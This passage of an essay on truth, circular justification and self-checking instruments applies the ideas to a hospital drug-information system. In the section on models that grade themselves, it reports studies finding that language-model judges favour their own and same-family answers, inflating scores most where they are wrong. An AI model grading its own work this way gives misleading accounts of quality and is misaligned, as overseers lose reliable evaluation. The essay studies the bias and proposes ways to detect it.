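In round 1, entry 21 becomes true because we guessed that entry 22 was true, and entry 22 becomes false because we guessed that entry 21 was false. Entries 21 to 23 have settled by round 3, and their final values are the same whatever guess we start from. Kripke's construction, which starts with every sentence undecided, leaves all three undecided. The liar (entry 24) changes value in every round, and the truth-teller (entry 25) keeps whatever value we first gave it.

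The same procedure shows what is wrong with documentation that defines "true" as "confirmed by experts" and "confirmed" as "shown to be true". In each round, "true" and "confirmed" swap values. If we guess that the metronidazole entry is both, it stays both, and if we guess that it is neither, it stays neither. No guess is ever corrected, so the definitions don't constrain which entries are true. Under the T-sentence for metronidazole, by contrast, one round replaces any guess with the value determined by the facts about the drug.

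The theory is hard to program because a finite number of revision rounds is not always enough. Suppose the first sentence in an infinite series is a logical truth, and each later sentence states that the previous one is true. If every sentence is initially assumed false, each sentence in the series eventually becomes true, but "Every sentence in the series is true" is still false after any finite number of rounds. Gupta and Belnap therefore continue beyond the finite rounds. A sentence that has not settled by then can take either value, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several competing rules for restricting that choice.

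### The problem of the criterion

None of this shows which drug entries are true. In a 1973 lecture, Roderick Chisholm described the difficulty with two questions: "What do we know?" and "How do we decide whether we know something?" Answering the first seems to require a method for telling knowledge from error, but choosing that method seems to require examples of knowledge that it correctly identifies.

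A particularist starts with examples. The hospital might take it as settled that disulfiram interacts with alcohol, and judge its sources by whether they report this. A methodist starts with a rule, such as "Believe double-blind trials before labels", and accepts whatever answers follow. A sceptic replies that neither is entitled to a starting point. Chisholm was a particularist and admitted that this begged the question against the other two. In practice a designer can alternate between examples and rules, using each to correct the other, as truth discovery algorithms do, but someone still has to supply the starting values.

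William Alston argued in the 1980s and 1990s that the same problem affects our most basic sources of belief, such as sense perception, memory and inductive reasoning. We can check a drug label against a trial, and the trial's instruments against other instruments, but eventually somebody has to look at a display. To show that looking is reliable, we might collect many cases where someone seemed to see a number and the number was there, but we would have to look to establish that it was there.

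Alston called this epistemic circularity and distinguished it from ordinary circular argument, because "perception is reliable" is not one of the premises. He concluded that the argument can still justify its conclusion if perception is in fact reliable and people may rely on it without first proving that it is. But a believer in crystal balls can construct a similar argument by consulting the ball. Alston gave some weight to a further difference between perception and crystal balls. By using our senses, we have learned how eyes work and made predictions that later observations could have contradicted but instead confirmed.

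### The gauge that checks itself

Jonathan Vogel (2000) used this kind of circularity to object to reliabilism, the view that a belief counts as knowledge if it is true and a reliable process produced it. In his example, Roxanne trusts her car's fuel gauge without ever checking its accuracy. She looks at the gauge, believes that the tank is as full as it reads, and notes that the gauge was right. After repeating this many times, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Stewart Cohen (2002) raised the same problem for any theory on which people can gain knowledge from a source before they know it is reliable.

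Vogel's gauge works, so reliabilists seem forced to say that Roxanne now *knows* it works. The table shows what happens if the needle is stuck at half.

| Morning | Fuel in the tank | Gauge | Right, judged by the gauge? | Right, judged by a dipstick? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | half | half | yes | yes |
| 2 | quarter | half | yes | no |
| 3 | full | half | yes | no |
| 4 | three-quarters | half | yes | no |

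The stuck gauge scores four out of four against its own readings and one out of four against the dipstick. A working gauge would also score four out of four against itself, so that score is no evidence about whether the gauge works. If Roxanne started with even odds, she should still have even odds after a thousand mornings of such checks. If a working gauge agrees with the dipstick 95% of the time and a stuck one 20% of the time, each agreement with the dipstick multiplies the odds that the gauge works by 0.95/0.2 = 4.75. Three independent agreements raise even odds to about 107 to 1.

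Some reliabilists, including James Van Cleve, accept that Roxanne can gain knowledge this way. They argue that if we always had to establish a source's reliability before using it, we could never start gaining knowledge. Others object that her procedure would lead her to judge every gauge reliable, so it is not a reliable way to find out which gauges work. Vogel anticipated this reply and pointed out that, with a good gauge, each step she takes is reliable.

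Cohen was drawn to a more coherentist answer, on which Roxanne comes to know the fuel level and the gauge's reliability together, rather than the fuel level first. She knows both once she has enough beliefs that support one another, for example about how far she has driven and when she last filled the tank. This describes well how people come to trust instruments. But beliefs can also support one another because they have a common source, as happened when one drug database copied another's mistakes.

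Michael Titelbaum (2010) proposed ruling out "no-lose investigations", which can support a hypothesis but never count against it. I find this the most useful answer for a designer because it doesn't require a theory of knowledge. Before running a test, the designer can ask what score a system with the feared fault would get. If a system without the fault would get the same score, the test can't detect that fault.

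By this standard, some circular tests are worth running. Roxanne could drive 200 kilometres without refuelling and see whether the needle falls. If it does, she has good evidence that the needle isn't stuck, even though she used the gauge to check itself. She has no evidence against the gauge always reading a quarter of a tank too high, because the needle would fall in that case too. Similarly, searching a drug database for contradictions between its entries can reveal some mistakes, but it would miss one that all the entries share.

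### Models that grade themselves

Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers because human grading is slow and expensive. A model that grades its own answers using the beliefs that produced them is in Roxanne's position, and a close copy of the model is only a slightly better grader. Suppose the hospital's system answers 80% of questions correctly and the grader accepts all of those answers. Suppose the grader also shares 87% of the system's mistakes, which is how often the models tested on Colombian law chose the same wrong option. The system's score would be 80 + 0.87 × 20 = 97.4%. If an update reduced its real accuracy to 60%, the score would fall only to 94.8%.

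In 2025 Evangelia Spiliopoulou and colleagues measured how much nine models favour their own responses when acting as judges, using more than 5,000 responses that human experts had also rated. After accounting for response quality, they found that some judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, systematically gave their own responses higher scores. These judges also favoured responses from other models in the same family.

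A preference for one's own answers isn't always a mistake, since a strong model's answers may be better. Another 2025 study, by Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues, used mathematics, factual questions and programming tasks with checkable answers to separate deserved preference from bias. Much of the preference that capable models showed for their own answers was deserved. Strong models were wrong less often than weaker ones, but when they were wrong, they favoured their own answers more. The bias was therefore worst on the questions where a hospital most needs a grader. Having models reason at length before judging reduced the bias. All these models are much weaker than the best of late 2026, so the size of the effect may have changed.

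Both studies needed human ratings or known answers to detect the bias, and a hospital could do the same on a small scale. It could insert answers its pharmacists know to be wrong, including mistakes the system has made, and count how many the grader accepts. A grader that accepts them all has failed, even if it is a copy of the system. For questions about doses, the grader could run a calculation instead of giving an opinion, because a program's output doesn't depend on what the model believes.

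### Theories that absorb later evidence

A system that acts on its beliefs can also change the evidence. Pavlovic and Pavlovic, in *From Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorem to the completeness of bot beliefs*, study languages that can describe any process their own interpreter can carry out. Programming languages are the main example. Their first result is that when what happens depends on which explanation people adopt, there is always an explanation that predicts exactly what happens when people adopt it. The proof uses a fixed-point construction like the one behind Gödel's theorem.

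They call such explanations self-confirming and compare them to the witches' prophecy that led Macbeth to kill the king. A medical example would be a system that warns patients to expect a reaction to metronidazole and so makes some of them feel ill from worry. The result doesn't guarantee a usable forecast in every case. For the patient who drinks if and only if the system predicts that he won't, the self-confirming "explanation" in a programming language would be a program that runs forever without making a prediction.

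For their second result, Pavlovic and Pavlovic construct explanations of a process that changes over time. These explanations predict each output and how the explanation itself will change, so no later observation conflicts with them. They call such explanations testable but unfalsifiable, and suggest that chatbots and other learning systems could settle into false beliefs that no further learning would correct.

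I think the theorem supports less than that. The construction starts from a description of the process and produces an explanation that gives the right output at every step. Evidence never refutes this explanation because it is correct about that process. To get a lasting *false* belief, we must also assume that the system can reinterpret its terms or influence what it observes, which Pavlovic and Pavlovic discuss but don't derive from the theorem. They also don't show that training would lead a system to such an explanation, and they acknowledge having tried their constructions only on toy examples.

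The hospital can still guard against forecasts that cause what they predict. It could record the system's predictions about metronidazole and show them to only a randomly chosen half of the patients and their doctors. If reactions were common among the patients who saw the warning and rare among the others, the warning would be causing many of the reactions that appear to confirm it.
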